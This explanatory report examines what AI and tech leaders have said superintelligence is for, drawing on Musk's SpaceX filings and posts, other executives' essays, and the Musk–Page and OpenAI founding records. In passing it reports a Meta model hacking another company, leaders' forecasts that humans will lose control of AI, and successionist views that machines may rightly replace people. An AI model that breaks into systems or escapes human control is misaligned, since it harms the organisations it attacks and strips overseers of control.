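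SpaceX gave human survival as its reason for leaving Earth. "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs," it wrote, in a line highlighted by Fortune. *The Phrase Elon Musk Slipped Into SpaceX's IPO Documents* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the company put the existential risk of living only on Earth at a probability of one, meaning that a catastrophe is certain sooner or later. The Moon would be a stepping stone to Mars and would allow what SpaceX called "terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth". City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions* complained that SpaceX said little about how these ventures would earn a return.

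Elsewhere in the filing SpaceX was much more cautious. According to Phillips, it admitted that the plan relies on technologies that do not yet exist. One is refuelling in space, which requires moving very cold propellant between tanks in low gravity, where liquid does not settle at the bottom. In its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (European version, June 2026), SpaceX warned that any failure or delay with Starship would delay or limit its growth plans, including computing in orbit, and described its AI infrastructure as "starting on Earth with the goal of extending to space".

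Jalopnik took the warnings as proof that SpaceX doesn't believe its own publicity. That goes too far, because securities law requires a company to disclose the main risks to its business, and people can sincerely pursue a plan they know may fail. The warnings do count against Musk's timetable. He assured Patel that space would be the cheapest place for AI within three years, but SpaceX gave investors no such assurance.

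### The pay awards

Musk's pay is tied to measurable targets for two parts of this vision. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026) reported that in January the board granted him 1 billion restricted shares in 15 equal tranches. The shares vest, or become fully his, only when he meets the conditions. Each tranche has its own target for SpaceX's market value, rising to $7.5 trillion. The award also requires what Fortune quotes as a "permanent human colony on Mars with at least 1 million inhabitants".

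Every tranche of Musk's award, including the first, requires the colony, so he gets nothing from it for raising the share price alone. He must also still be working for SpaceX when the board certifies the result. The award has no deadline, but Musk is 55, so in practice he has a few decades.

The second award is for about 300 million shares. It replaced an earlier one from xAI and depends on SpaceX's market value and on data centres in space that deliver 100 terawatts of computing power a year. The United States uses about half a terawatt of electricity on average. Patel put all the computing in the world at 20 to 25 gigawatts, so the target is at least 4,000 times the present total. Musk's estimate of what launches from Earth can achieve implies that getting that much into orbit would take a century, so in practice the award depends on industry on the Moon.

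### How much the filing proves

The Kardashev target in the prospectus is harder to dismiss as a slip or a joke than a quickly written post, because lawyers and directors reviewed it knowing that investors could sue. The pay conditions are even better evidence, because a board sets such conditions when it wants the executive to achieve them. The Mars shares would be worth $135 billion even at the expected offering price of $135 each. Under the distinctions drawn earlier, the Kardashev target and the goals in the pay conditions are aims.

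This filing shows more about one person's private wishes than securities filings usually do, because Musk controls the company. Each of his Class B shares carries ten votes, while the Class A shares offered to the public carry one. In the European prospectus, SpaceX put his share of the votes at 84.3% before the offering and about 83.6% after it. (Bloomberg reported 85.1% in May.) He can elect and remove a majority of the directors, so the board is very unlikely to have set him a goal he didn't want.

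Musk's control of SpaceX also weakens the awards as a constraint on him. Directors who owe him their seats could change the conditions, as they did when they replaced the xAI award. Neither award obliges anyone to settle Mars or put large numbers of computers in space. SpaceX must give Musk the shares if a million people live on Mars, but if nobody ever goes, he only forgoes them. He was due to hold about 6.1 billion shares after the offering, so he would profit from a successful satellite business with or without a colony.

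The legal review also has limits. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus, and the German regulator that approved the European version checked only that it was complete, comprehensible and consistent. SpaceX used "we believe" in many of its grandest claims, and courts give companies more latitude for statements of belief and general optimism than for statements of fact. SpaceX also had good reason to make the future sound exciting, because it was trying to raise about $75 billion.

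The larger award offers a billion shares for a million human inhabitants on Mars, and the line about dinosaurs concerns human extinction. Someone who wanted machines to replace humanity would have little reason to offer that award. The filing is strong evidence that Musk aims to expand into space, with a great deal of AI involved. It does not support the claim that he wants machines to replace humanity, and the Mars award counts somewhat against that claim.

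### The post of 5 October 2026

On 5 October Musk posted that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". He was replying to a user who had remarked that Musk was already calling the technology "SI" in a 2014 post. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) presented the reply as a recasting of his 2014 warning, in which he had hoped that people were not just a boot loader.

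*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many people took Musk to mean superintelligence should replace our species. Among the reactions Torres collected, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called the post terrifying and wrote that the richest man in the world "is ready to replace humans with machines". Marcus was sharing a comment by the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who thought Musk's endgame was "finally clear". Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, wrote that Musk had claimed "we are building a successor species" and had suggested that AI models have moral standing. Torres discusses the post as part of what he calls Silicon Valley's "pro-extinctionism".

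Mowshowitz had come to a similar view months earlier. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, he reads Musk as content so long as the future contains conscious and intelligent AIs, whether or not humans survive. His reading carries some weight because it draws on a long interview rather than a single post.

The critics are right that Musk was expressing approval and not just making a prediction, because he called the outcome a "great success." But the post does not mention replacement, and the phrase "successor species" is Ball's. The boot loader metaphor also does not settle what happens to humans. A boot loader hands over control, which fits the critics' reading, but it also stays in storage because the computer needs it at the next restart. Musk made a similar point in 2024 when he called biological intelligence a backstop.

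It is reasonable to read Musk's remark as a joke. He was bantering with a fan about a phrase he had coined twelve years before. The joke is that if humans are only a boot loader, we can at least be a good one, which applies an engineer's test of success to the whole human race. Mowshowitz, who calls Musk an "unreliable narrator", would warn against taking any single remark of his at face value. But the first half of the sentence describes his company's plans. SpaceX proposes to put AI into space, and part of Musk's pay depends on it.

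The post can also be read as a remark about a future Musk thinks is coming anyway. He had said in July that people would probably lose control within ten years, and he repeated the point to Isaacson two weeks after the post. On this reading, he hopes the machines will do something magnificent once people have lost control, which is different from hoping that they will displace people.

Musk came closest to a clarification in the first episode of Tablet magazine's *God Coded* podcast, released on 1 December. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says 'Good Chance' Humans Are Made in God's Image* (2026) concentrated on his comparison of people to the gods of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. The interviewer also asked whether it would be a tragedy or a law of nature if humans were only a boot loader. In the Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克在《编码上帝》访谈中称人类或为超级AI启动程序* (2026), Musk answers that digital intelligence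 will outweigh biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, and that even trillions of people could not match it. He says humans should still remain as a last line of safety, even if technology greatly increases their own intelligence. His reason is that nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, whereas people are adaptable and resilient, at least on Earth.

This reason for keeping people around is less reassuring than it sounds, because it values them as insurance for the machines and would no longer apply once the machines had proved that they could look after themselves. But Musk went on to say that the future he likes best is the one in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, where people matter for their own sake and superintelligent machines are friendly guardians who help them flourish and have children. He also said that he wanted AI to learn to value human freedom,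 and recalled telling Google's co-founder Larry Page that the future must contain humans as well as machine consciousness.

Musk's answer is hard to reconcile with Marcus's claim that Musk is ready to replace humans. It is consistent with the Mars award, which the board granted nine months before anyone had a reason to explain away the October post. It does not rule out Mowshowitz's reading, because a person can prefer a future with humans and still think that one without them would be a success.

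## What the leaders of other AI companies have said

Most of the quotations in arguments about what superintelligence is for come from Altman and Musk. The heads of the other large AI companies mostly describe a future of abundance in which people stay in charge. Some also expect people to reach the stars, live far longer or merge with machines. These leaders disagree about whether people will still have jobs and whether an AI could ever deserve moral concern.

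### Demis Hassabis

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, told WIRED in 2025 that if everything goes well, AGI should bring "radical abundance, a kind of golden era". NDTV quoted him as expecting AGI to solve "root-node problems" (problems whose solution opens the way to solving many others), such as curing terrible diseases and finding new sources of energy. People would then "travel to the stars and colonise the galaxy", which he thought would begin in 2030.

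Hassabis's date for settling the galaxy is less extreme than it looks, because he can only have meant when settlement would begin. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so even ships travelling at nearly the speed of light would need tens of thousands of years to settle it. He may also have meant the date to apply to the golden era in general. He was expressing a hope, since he made it depend on everything going well, and in his version humans make the journey. Fortune (2025) called his line of thinking "more abstract" than the usual executive talk about the future of work.

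Hassabis's main reason for building AI seems to be science rather than space. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), James Manyika introduces him as someone whose ultimate goal was always to solve problems in science and "understand the deepest mysteries of the universe". Musk also gives understanding the universe as a purpose, but Hassabis usually talks about laboratories rather than the satellites Musk describes. In October 2026, he said AGI could change scientific research first, particularly physics, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

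Hassabis's forecasts for AGI have moved closer. At Stanford in May 2026, according to a Chinese-language summary on the blogging site udn, he predicted AGI around 2030, give or take a year, and said the world was in the "foothills of the singularity". 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) reported that by October he had told The Wall Street Journal Magazine it might come in 2028 or 2029. Between those two forecasts, he published an essay on safeguards, and TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* quoted him calling the remaining time a "precious window before AGI arrives".

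Google DeepMind has also begun to publish other people's ideas about a good future. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for the company's new DeepMind Institute, Stephen Cave (2026) argues that averting apocalypse is not enough. He says people also need visions of utopia, but must hold them with humility because of what utopians did in the twentieth century. Cave is a Cambridge academic, so his essay is evidence of what the company is willing to publish, but only weak evidence of what Hassabis believes.

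Hassabis may not be the one who decides what his AI is for. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* calls creating AGI his life's goal and says he needs Google's computers to reach it. When he joined Google, he got the company to pledge never to use DeepMind's AI for military purposes or weapons. Ten years later, the pledge was gone and Google was selling its AI services to armed forces.

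### Dario Amodei

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described the future he hopes for in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and tries to predict what it would achieve in its first five to ten years.

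Amodei borrows his method from economics. Just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, a research team waiting for cells to grow gains little from extra intelligence. He says that other factors can limit what intelligence achieves, including missing data, the speed of the physical world, human institutions and the laws of physics. He therefore rejects the idea of a singularity that transforms the world within days.

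He thinks biology would still speed up enormously. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck, and many could have been made sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. From this he infers that AI could raise the rate of discovery tenfold and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years.

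The CRISPR example supports Amodei's argument less well than he suggests. Part of the delay came from a shortage of data, because biologists could only recognise CRISPR as a defence against viruses once they had sequenced enough viruses to find matches. Amodei says a lack of data is one of the obstacles that intelligence cannot always overcome. His tenfold figure is an informed guess, and he calls it a guess.

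If Amodei is right, medicine would defeat most diseases and double the human lifespan to about 150. People might then reach "escape velocity", where treatments for ageing arrive fast enough that most people alive today could live as long as they want. They would control their weight, appearance and reproduction. AI would also help cure mental illness and make experiences of love, beauty and insight more common. Amodei uses the term "biological freedom" for the idea that everyone should be able to choose "what they want to become".

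He leaves out uploading and space on purpose. He writes that people often discuss radical futures in a "sci-fi" tone, with uploaded minds and space exploration, which makes the claims seem unreal and brings in unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable. He also dislikes it when company leaders talk like prophets leading people to salvation. But he says his complaint is not about whether the technologies are possible or likely. He thinks uploading is "almost certainly possible in principle" and expects it to take longer than his five-to-ten-year timeframe.

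Amodei rarely mentions posthuman futures, but that alone does not show that he opposes them. People who live for centuries, choose their bodies and have better minds would fit much of what Bostrom meant by "posthuman". In a footnote, Amodei tells readers who find his vision tame that tame is good, because people can handle only so much change at once.

At the end of the essay, Amodei breaks his own rule and brings up Banks's *Culture* novels, which Musk named as his favourite future. Amodei admires the Culture's values of fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy, and believes they tend to win in the long run. He doesn't mention that superintelligent machines run the Culture. His and Musk's shared praise for the novels therefore doesn't show that they agree on whether people should govern themselves.

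Amodei is least sure about work. He thinks people will find meaning in relationships and difficult projects even when an AI could do everything better, much as he enjoys video games that other people play better than he does. He worries more about how people will earn a living. He expects that AI will eventually become so capable and cheap that the present economy stops making sense. One replacement he considers is a capitalist economy of AI systems, which would give people resources for whatever the systems judge worth rewarding. This closely resembles Moravec's robot economy, except that Moravec's humans get their income by voting for taxes. Amodei says every option he can imagine has plenty of problems.

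Amodei turned to the risks in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). Here he does discuss uploads, writing that they "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations" but carry risks he finds "disquieting". He worries that attempts to make people smarter could also make them unstable or hungry for power. He imagines AI constantly watching people and telling them what to do and say, so that they lead good lives but have no freedom and no pride in what they accomplish. He is blunter about jobs than he was in 2024, writing, "In the end AI will be able to do everything".

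Amodei therefore doesn't withdraw his first essay in the second. He still believes there is a "hugely better world" on the other side of the danger, and he sees a way to slow AI's development, but only slightly. He also rejects prophecies of doom for the same reason he rejected prophecies of salvation. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei dismisses other people's warnings as religion or science fiction while opening his own with a scene from the film *Contact*. As a complaint about tone, this is fair, since calling an argument quasi-religious doesn't refute it. But Amodei also gives separate reasons for doubting that AI will inevitably seek power.

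### Mustafa Suleyman

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now runs Microsoft AI. In November 2025 he announced a superintelligence team and published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, in which he promises to keep humanity "at the top of the food chain". He defines humanist superintelligence as very advanced AI that always serves people.

His reasoning starts from control. Suleyman distinguishes containing an AI, which means securing and limiting it, from aligning it, which means making it care enough about people not to harm them. A system that keeps improving itself would need both, "in perpetuity", and every company, government and amateur would have to get them right. He has met nobody with a reassuring account of how to do that. He therefore proposes to build a different kind of superintelligence, under these conditions:

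- It should mostly specialise in particular domains, such as medicine.
- It should have real restrictions on its autonomy.
- Developers should contain it as well as align it.
- As he put it in *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, a shorter article for Project Syndicate, it must "forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity".

Suleyman's example of a specialised system is one that diagnoses difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It got 85 per cent right, compared with about 20 per cent for the best doctors. A system like that could save many lives without being able to run a company or design its successor. His other main example is the AI companion he promises everyone, which would help them learn, act, be productive and feel supported. It fits his conditions badly, because an assistant with duties that broad is close to the general-purpose AI he wants to avoid.

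Mustafa Suleyman told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". Particle.news' *Mustafa Suleyman Sets 'Humanist Superintelligence' Red Lines* summarised a Bloomberg interview in which he said Microsoft would withhold superintelligence until it had proved that people could control it. The aim and its limit are clear, but the commitment isn't binding, because Microsoft would decide what counts as proof. The announcement also suited Microsoft's business. Fortune (2025) explained that the company's contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train. Microsoft was therefore entering late, and Suleyman needed to say how it differed from its competitors.

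His promise to "support and grow human roles, not take them away" is hard to reconcile with his forecasts. According to a Fortune headline, he gave it 18 months "for all white-collar work to be automated by AI". The headline may exaggerate, but if he expects anything close to that, people would stay at the top of the food chain but lose a great many of their current roles.

Suleyman also wants people never to treat AI as conscious. In a blog post quoted by Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he writes that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer" and that this "is how they must remain". He fears that believing otherwise would rupture society's political and ethical frameworks. The first statement is a factual claim about present AI, but the second is a demand about future AI, which makes sense only if somebody could build a conscious machine. If somebody built one anyway,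 his worry about social disruption would not show that it could not suffer. A post on the forum LessWrong that shared his essay called it an honest attempt to grapple with the future, but warned that he might end up denying that people could have any valid ethical concerns about digital minds.

### Mark Zuckerberg

Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, wants everyone to have a superintelligence of their own. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a memo of July 2025, he wrote that others in the industry, whom he did not name, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards "automating all valuable work", after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output". His version would instead help people reach their goals, have adventures and be better friends. It would also see what they see and hear what they hear through devices such as glasses, which Meta sells.

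He expanded the memo into a philosophy in *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026. He wrote that the main purpose of superintelligence is invention, not automation. He argued that a person can ask only so many questions in a day, but AI could invent an unlimited number of valuable things for them. He predicted personal tutors, cures for rare conditions, companies of one or two people, and eventually more employment. He did not mention uploading minds or settling other planets, and of these leaders he describes the future that most resembles the present.

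Zuckerberg's main argument is against concentrating the power of superintelligence. He doubts that anyone can build a single superintelligence that is good for everybody, because people's values conflict and it would have to favour some over others. He would rather have billions of AIs, each aligned with its own user, that compete and keep one another in check. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win in court even when they were wrong, but he thinks trials would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

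The analogy works where both sides need about the same resources, as in a trial. It works much less well for biological weapons, where one attacker could do more damage than many defenders could prevent. Zuckerberg answers that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have, and that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples begin to emerge. Waiting for examples is a poor plan when the first one could be a pandemic. The essay was also awkwardly timed. It came days after a Meta model had hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

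Recursive self-improvement is harder for him to answer. He concedes that a self-improving AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing power, and could then outweigh everyone else while running on a fraction of the world's computers. He proposes that companies devote the large majority of their computing power to people's own goals. By his own figure, that isn't enough, because a system with a hundredfold advantage would need only about 1 per cent of the world's computing power to match the rest. The balance holds only if the improvements spread quickly to the AIs that people direct, or if several companies reach this stage together, which he mentions as a possibility.

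He also argues that once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers "will have solved alignment" with individuals' interests, because nobody would adopt an agent they didn't trust. But people adopt many things that work against their interests. Altman gave social media feeds as his example of misaligned AI, and Meta runs some of the most widely used feeds.

Zuckerberg is less consistent about giving the technology away. In the 2025 memo, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released for anyone to download and modify, a caution Nolan (2025) highlighted in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*. A year later, Zuckerberg said Meta would soon resume releasing some models this way.

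### Ilya Sutskever and Ray Kurzweil

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he favoured building an AI that cares about sentient life in general. He thought this might be easier than making it care only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient, and people seem to understand other creatures with the same parts of the brain they use to understand themselves. Patel replied that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so humans would be a tiny share of the beings it cared about. Sutskever admitted that his criterion might not be the best one.

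He also explained why he doubts that a personal AI for everybody would keep people in charge for long. The AI might earn its owner's money, argue for their interests in politics and send them a short report, and the owner would tell it to carry on, no longer taking part themselves. His solution, which he said he didn't like, was for people to become part AI through a much better version of Neuralink's implants, so that they would understand whatever the AI understood. His reason for supporting a merger differs from Altman's in 2017, which was to prevent a war between species.

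Ray Kurzweil told Fortune in November 2026 that the point of humans is to reach greater frontiers. He said that putting language and purpose inside a machine is "a way of us expanding who we are", and that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans". Fortune identified him as an adviser to Subsense, a brain-computer interface company, so he has a business interest in humans merging with machines, but he was predicting that merger long before he had this interest.

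His definition, like Moravec's, comes close to settling the matter by choice of words. If a machine counts as part of humanity because people made it and it can think, then a world with no living people could still be a human one, and succession is impossible. In the same feature, the philosopher Susan Schneider warned that after too many enhancements "the person who remains may not even be you", and that each person who enhances might end their own life without knowing it. Kurzweil can reply that people already change a great deal between childhood and old age, but that reply is more convincing for gradual changes than for replacing large parts of a brain.

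### Masayoshi Son and Eddie Wu

Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, told shareholders in June 2024 that he believed he had been born to bring about artificial superintelligence. Few leaders have stated an aim in such personal terms. He expected superintelligence to be 10,000 times as intelligent as people and to arrive within about ten years, but he was much less clear about how people would live alongside it.

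Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, made superintelligence a company goal at its cloud-computing conference in Hangzhou in September 2025. He said AGI was certain to arrive but was only a starting point. He expected AGI to free people from most of their daily work, and a superintelligence that improves itself and surpasses humans in every area to follow. He expected that superintelligence to solve problems in medicine, materials and energy, and perhaps to make interstellar travel possible.

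These two speeches, and Hassabis's career in London, show that people outside California also talk this way. They are weaker evidence that people in Japan and China arrived at the aims independently, because Son studied at Berkeley and has put billions of dollars into OpenAI, and Wu was addressing an industry that follows American laboratories closely. Both men also wanted money from their audiences, Son from investors and Wu from customers for computing power.

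### Where the leaders contradict one another

The leaders disagree most sharply about work. Zuckerberg says he doesn't understand why anyone who thinks AI will eliminate most jobs "would rush to build that future". Amodei expects AI to do everything eventually, but he believes that if one company refuses to build it, others will build it nearly as fast, and that if the democracies stop, authoritarian countries will carry on.

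Zuckerberg thinks people will keep their jobs because computing power will always be finite, so it will make more sense to use it for valuable inventions than for work people already do. This is a version of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Amodei accepts the principle for the early years. But he argues that if AIs become thousands of times more productive than people, even small costs of dealing with a person could outweigh the gains from trade, and wages could be very low. If the computing power needed for a day's office work cost one dollar, an employer would have little reason to pay a person much more than that. So even if people keep their jobs, as Zuckerberg expects, they may not earn enough to live on.

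Suleyman wants AI to stay subordinate to people forever. Zuckerberg writes that letting an AI direct its own goals "is not inherently harmful", as long as people hold most of the power overall. Musk expects people to lose control regardless. A developer who followed Suleyman would refuse to build the self-improving system that Zuckerberg thinks every laboratory must run to keep up.

The leaders also disagree about whether AI will or should be conscious. Sutskever expects superintelligence to be sentient and hopes to make use of that, whereas Suleyman says AI must never become conscious. Hassabis takes a position between them. The summary of his Stanford talk describes two "Rubicons", first building a general intelligence without consciousness and then building one with it. He thinks people should not cross the second lightly before science understands consciousness, and that a few companies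 should not decide alone. Henry Shevlin, his company's in-house philosopher, told Fortune he expects many researchers to regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon.

The table sets these positions beside those of Altman and Musk.

| Leader | Future described | Role left for humans | Form of statement | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Abundance, with merger as an option | Deciding how far AI may surpass them | Aim with conditions, in essays and interviews | 2015–2026 |
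| Elon Musk, SpaceX | Expansion into space, with mostly digital intelligence | A backstop for the machines, and settlers on Mars | Forecasts in interviews; aims in a prospectus and pay awards | 2014–2026 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Abundance, then expansion into space | Travellers to the stars | Hope, in an interview | 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Abundance, with much longer lives and perhaps uploading later | Relationships and projects they choose, once AI can do all the work | Hope, then fear, in essays | October 2024 and January 2026 |
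| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Abundance from specialised, subordinate AI | Permanently in control | Aim with limits, in essays | November 2025 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Abundance through a personal superintelligence for everyone | Inventing, running small businesses and directing their own AIs | Aim, in company essays | July 2025 and August 2026 |
| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | AI that cares for sentient life, with merger as a way to keep people involved | Partly AI themselves | Aim, and a solution he dislikes, in an interview | November 2025 |
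| Ray Kurzweil, futurist | Merger | Expanding into machines that he counts as part of humanity | Forecast and hope, in a magazine | November 2026 |
| Masayoshi Son, SoftBank | Superintelligence 10,000 times as intelligent as people | Mostly left open | Aim, at a shareholders' meeting | June 2024 |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | Abundance from self-improving AI, perhaps with interstellar travel | Free from most daily work | Aim and forecast, in a conference speech | September 2025 |

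## Court records and reported conversations

The preceding sections draw on leaders' public statements. Some of what they said to one another is also known from accounts of an argument between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page, and from emails and testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

### The argument in Napa Valley

The fullest account by a named witness other than Musk comes from Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of AI. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes a party that Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley, gave in Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. Over dinner, Page told Tegmark that whether machines would be conscious was a red herring. Later, after cocktails, Page and Musk argued about AI into the early hours while a growing circle of guests listened.

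According to Tegmark, Page saw digital life as a "natural and desirable" next stage in the evolution of the cosmos. He thought things would almost certainly turn out well if people gave digital minds their freedom instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Page also thought that life should spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. He worried that paranoia about AI would delay all this, or that the military would take over the technology. Musk kept asking Page why he was so sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page called Musk a "speciesist" (the sources spell it several ways), meaning someone who treats a life form as inferior just because it is made of silicon.

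Tegmark was summarising from memory two years later, and he had a connection to Musk, who had promised in January 2015 to fund an AI safety research programme with Tegmark's institute. But Tegmark writes warmly about Page and had no obvious reason to make him look bad. He does not report Page saying that human extinction would be acceptable.

Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in their New York Times investigation *Ego, fear and money*, also place the argument at the July 2015 party. In their version, Page said that humans would eventually merge with machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. He was therefore predicting both a merger and something close to succession, since a merged human could lose that competition. The reporters interviewed two unnamed people who had been at the party. One could have been Tegmark, so the two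 accounts may not be independent.

Page seems never to have given his own version in public. His known remarks about Musk are friendly and don't concern AI. He told the biographer Ashlee Vance that Musk was "kind of homeless" and would email to ask if he could stay the night. Fortune (2023) repeated the comment when reporting that the two no longer speak. At the TED conference in March 2014, Page called Musk's wish to go to Mars "a worthy goal". Such praise would be odd from someone indifferent to human survival, though he may simply have admired the ambition.

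### Musk's retellings

Musk has told the story many times. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson about late-night talks at Page's house, in an interview that Futurism covered. His biographer, Isaacson, gave a longer version that September in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023). Musk's lawyers repeated it in his first *Complaint* (2024) against OpenAI. Musk told it under oath on 28 April 2026, as Roytburg reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes his testimony about Page at greater length.

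| Account | Setting | View attributed to Page |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 2017 | Napa Valley, July 2015 | Digital life is the desirable next step, and the outcome will almost certainly be good |
| Musk to Carlson, April 2023 | Page's house in Palo Alto, undated | He wanted "basically a digital god" as soon as possible |
| Isaacson, September 2023 | Napa Valley, Musk's 2013 birthday party | If machines surpass humans, that is the next stage of evolution, and a conscious machine would be just as valuable |
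| Metz and colleagues, December 2023 | Napa Valley, July 2015 | Humans will merge with machines, and the best intelligence will win |
| Musk's complaint, February 2024 | An exchange in 2013 | Human irrelevance or extinction would merely be the next stage of evolution |
| Musk's testimony, April 2026 | A meeting in 2015 | If AI wiped out all humans, that would be fine so long as AI survived |

The two men argued about this more than once, which would explain the conflicting dates. Isaacson reports that Musk raised the dangers of AI "almost obsessively" when he stayed with Page. The complaint adds no independent support for 2013, because Musk's lawyers evidently took the passage from Isaacson. They quote Musk as having warned that AI systems "might replace humans, making our species irrelevant or even extinct". Isaacson had published those words nearly six months earlier as his own paraphrase,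 and the lawyers kept a stray hyphen from his text.

The changes in Page's reported position are harder to explain. In Tegmark's version, Page expects things to go well. In Musk's 2026 testimony, Page is content for everyone to die. Only Musk has attributed that view to him, and he did so eleven years after the party, while suing a competitor in a case where the anecdote made Musk look like humanity's defender. Tegmark may have softened what he heard, and Musk's oath gives his account some weight. But Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) called the story "oft-told", and people tend to embellish stories they tell often.

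Musk also told the court, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist.'" An insult at the July 2015 party can't literally be the reason, because Altman and Musk were already discussing the new laboratory by email in May and June. An earlier insult could have played a part, but Musk testified that the meeting took place in 2015. He has also given different accounts of how the friendship ended. According to Metz and colleagues, he called the insult "the last straw" and the two stopped speaking soon after the party. On the stand, he said Page refused to speak to him again after he recruited Ilya Sutskever, which would mean they fell out at least partly over staff.

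In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore offers Page as a possible example of such a figure and cites a remark by the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier that people with such views are few but influential. The evidence about Page supports a weaker claim. While running Google, he very probably argued that digital life should come next and that preferring humans to it was a prejudice. That is a successionist hope, or close to one. Google had bought DeepMind by then, but a search company would be expected to want the best AI laboratory in the world whatever its head believed.

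### What the founders wrote to one another

Musk's fear of AI began with a conversation that is better documented than the one in Napa. In 2012 he told Demis Hassabis that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if civilisation on Earth collapsed. Hassabis, who described the meeting to Isaacson, replied that superintelligent machines were another threat, and Metz and colleagues report that he said they could follow people to Mars. Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it. When he learned in late 2013 that Google wanted to buy the company, he tried to arrange a rival offer and told Hassabis, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry."

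The same fear appears in the emails that led to OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that it might be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Musk replied that night, "Probably worth a conversation." The exchange is reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. On 24 June Altman proposed a mission to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest".

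Ten years later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman was still arguing for spreading superintelligence widely, so his private and public aims agree on this point. His earlier private statement of the mission did not mention merging with machines or settling space. He wanted to build the first general AI, which means he intended from the start to win a race against Google.

PBS News' *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* reported that Musk was asked under cross-examination about emails from before OpenAI's founding in which he had discussed whether an ordinary for-profit company would be better. According to The Verge (2024), Altman told Musk in September 2016 that Microsoft was offering $60 million of computing for $10 million if OpenAI would give feedback on Microsoft's products and promote them. Musk said the idea made him "feel nauseous", and Altman came back with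 an offer that didn't require promotion.

The sharpest exchanges were about control. By 2017 the founders had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money and were negotiating over a for-profit company. That September Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk in an email that the structure he wanted could leave him with sole control of AGI. They shared his worry that Hassabis might use AGI to become a dictator, and for the same reason they did not want to give Musk the power to do so. They also asked Altman why he wanted to be chief executive, whether AGI was really his main motivation, and how it fitted with his political goals. When the emails came out, ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* used the word "dictatorship" in its headline.

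This email is some of the best evidence about motive in the record, because two insiders wrote it to the men concerned during the negotiation, years before anyone sued. It shows that the insiders doubted both men, but not that their doubts were justified, and they had their own interest in who ended up in charge.

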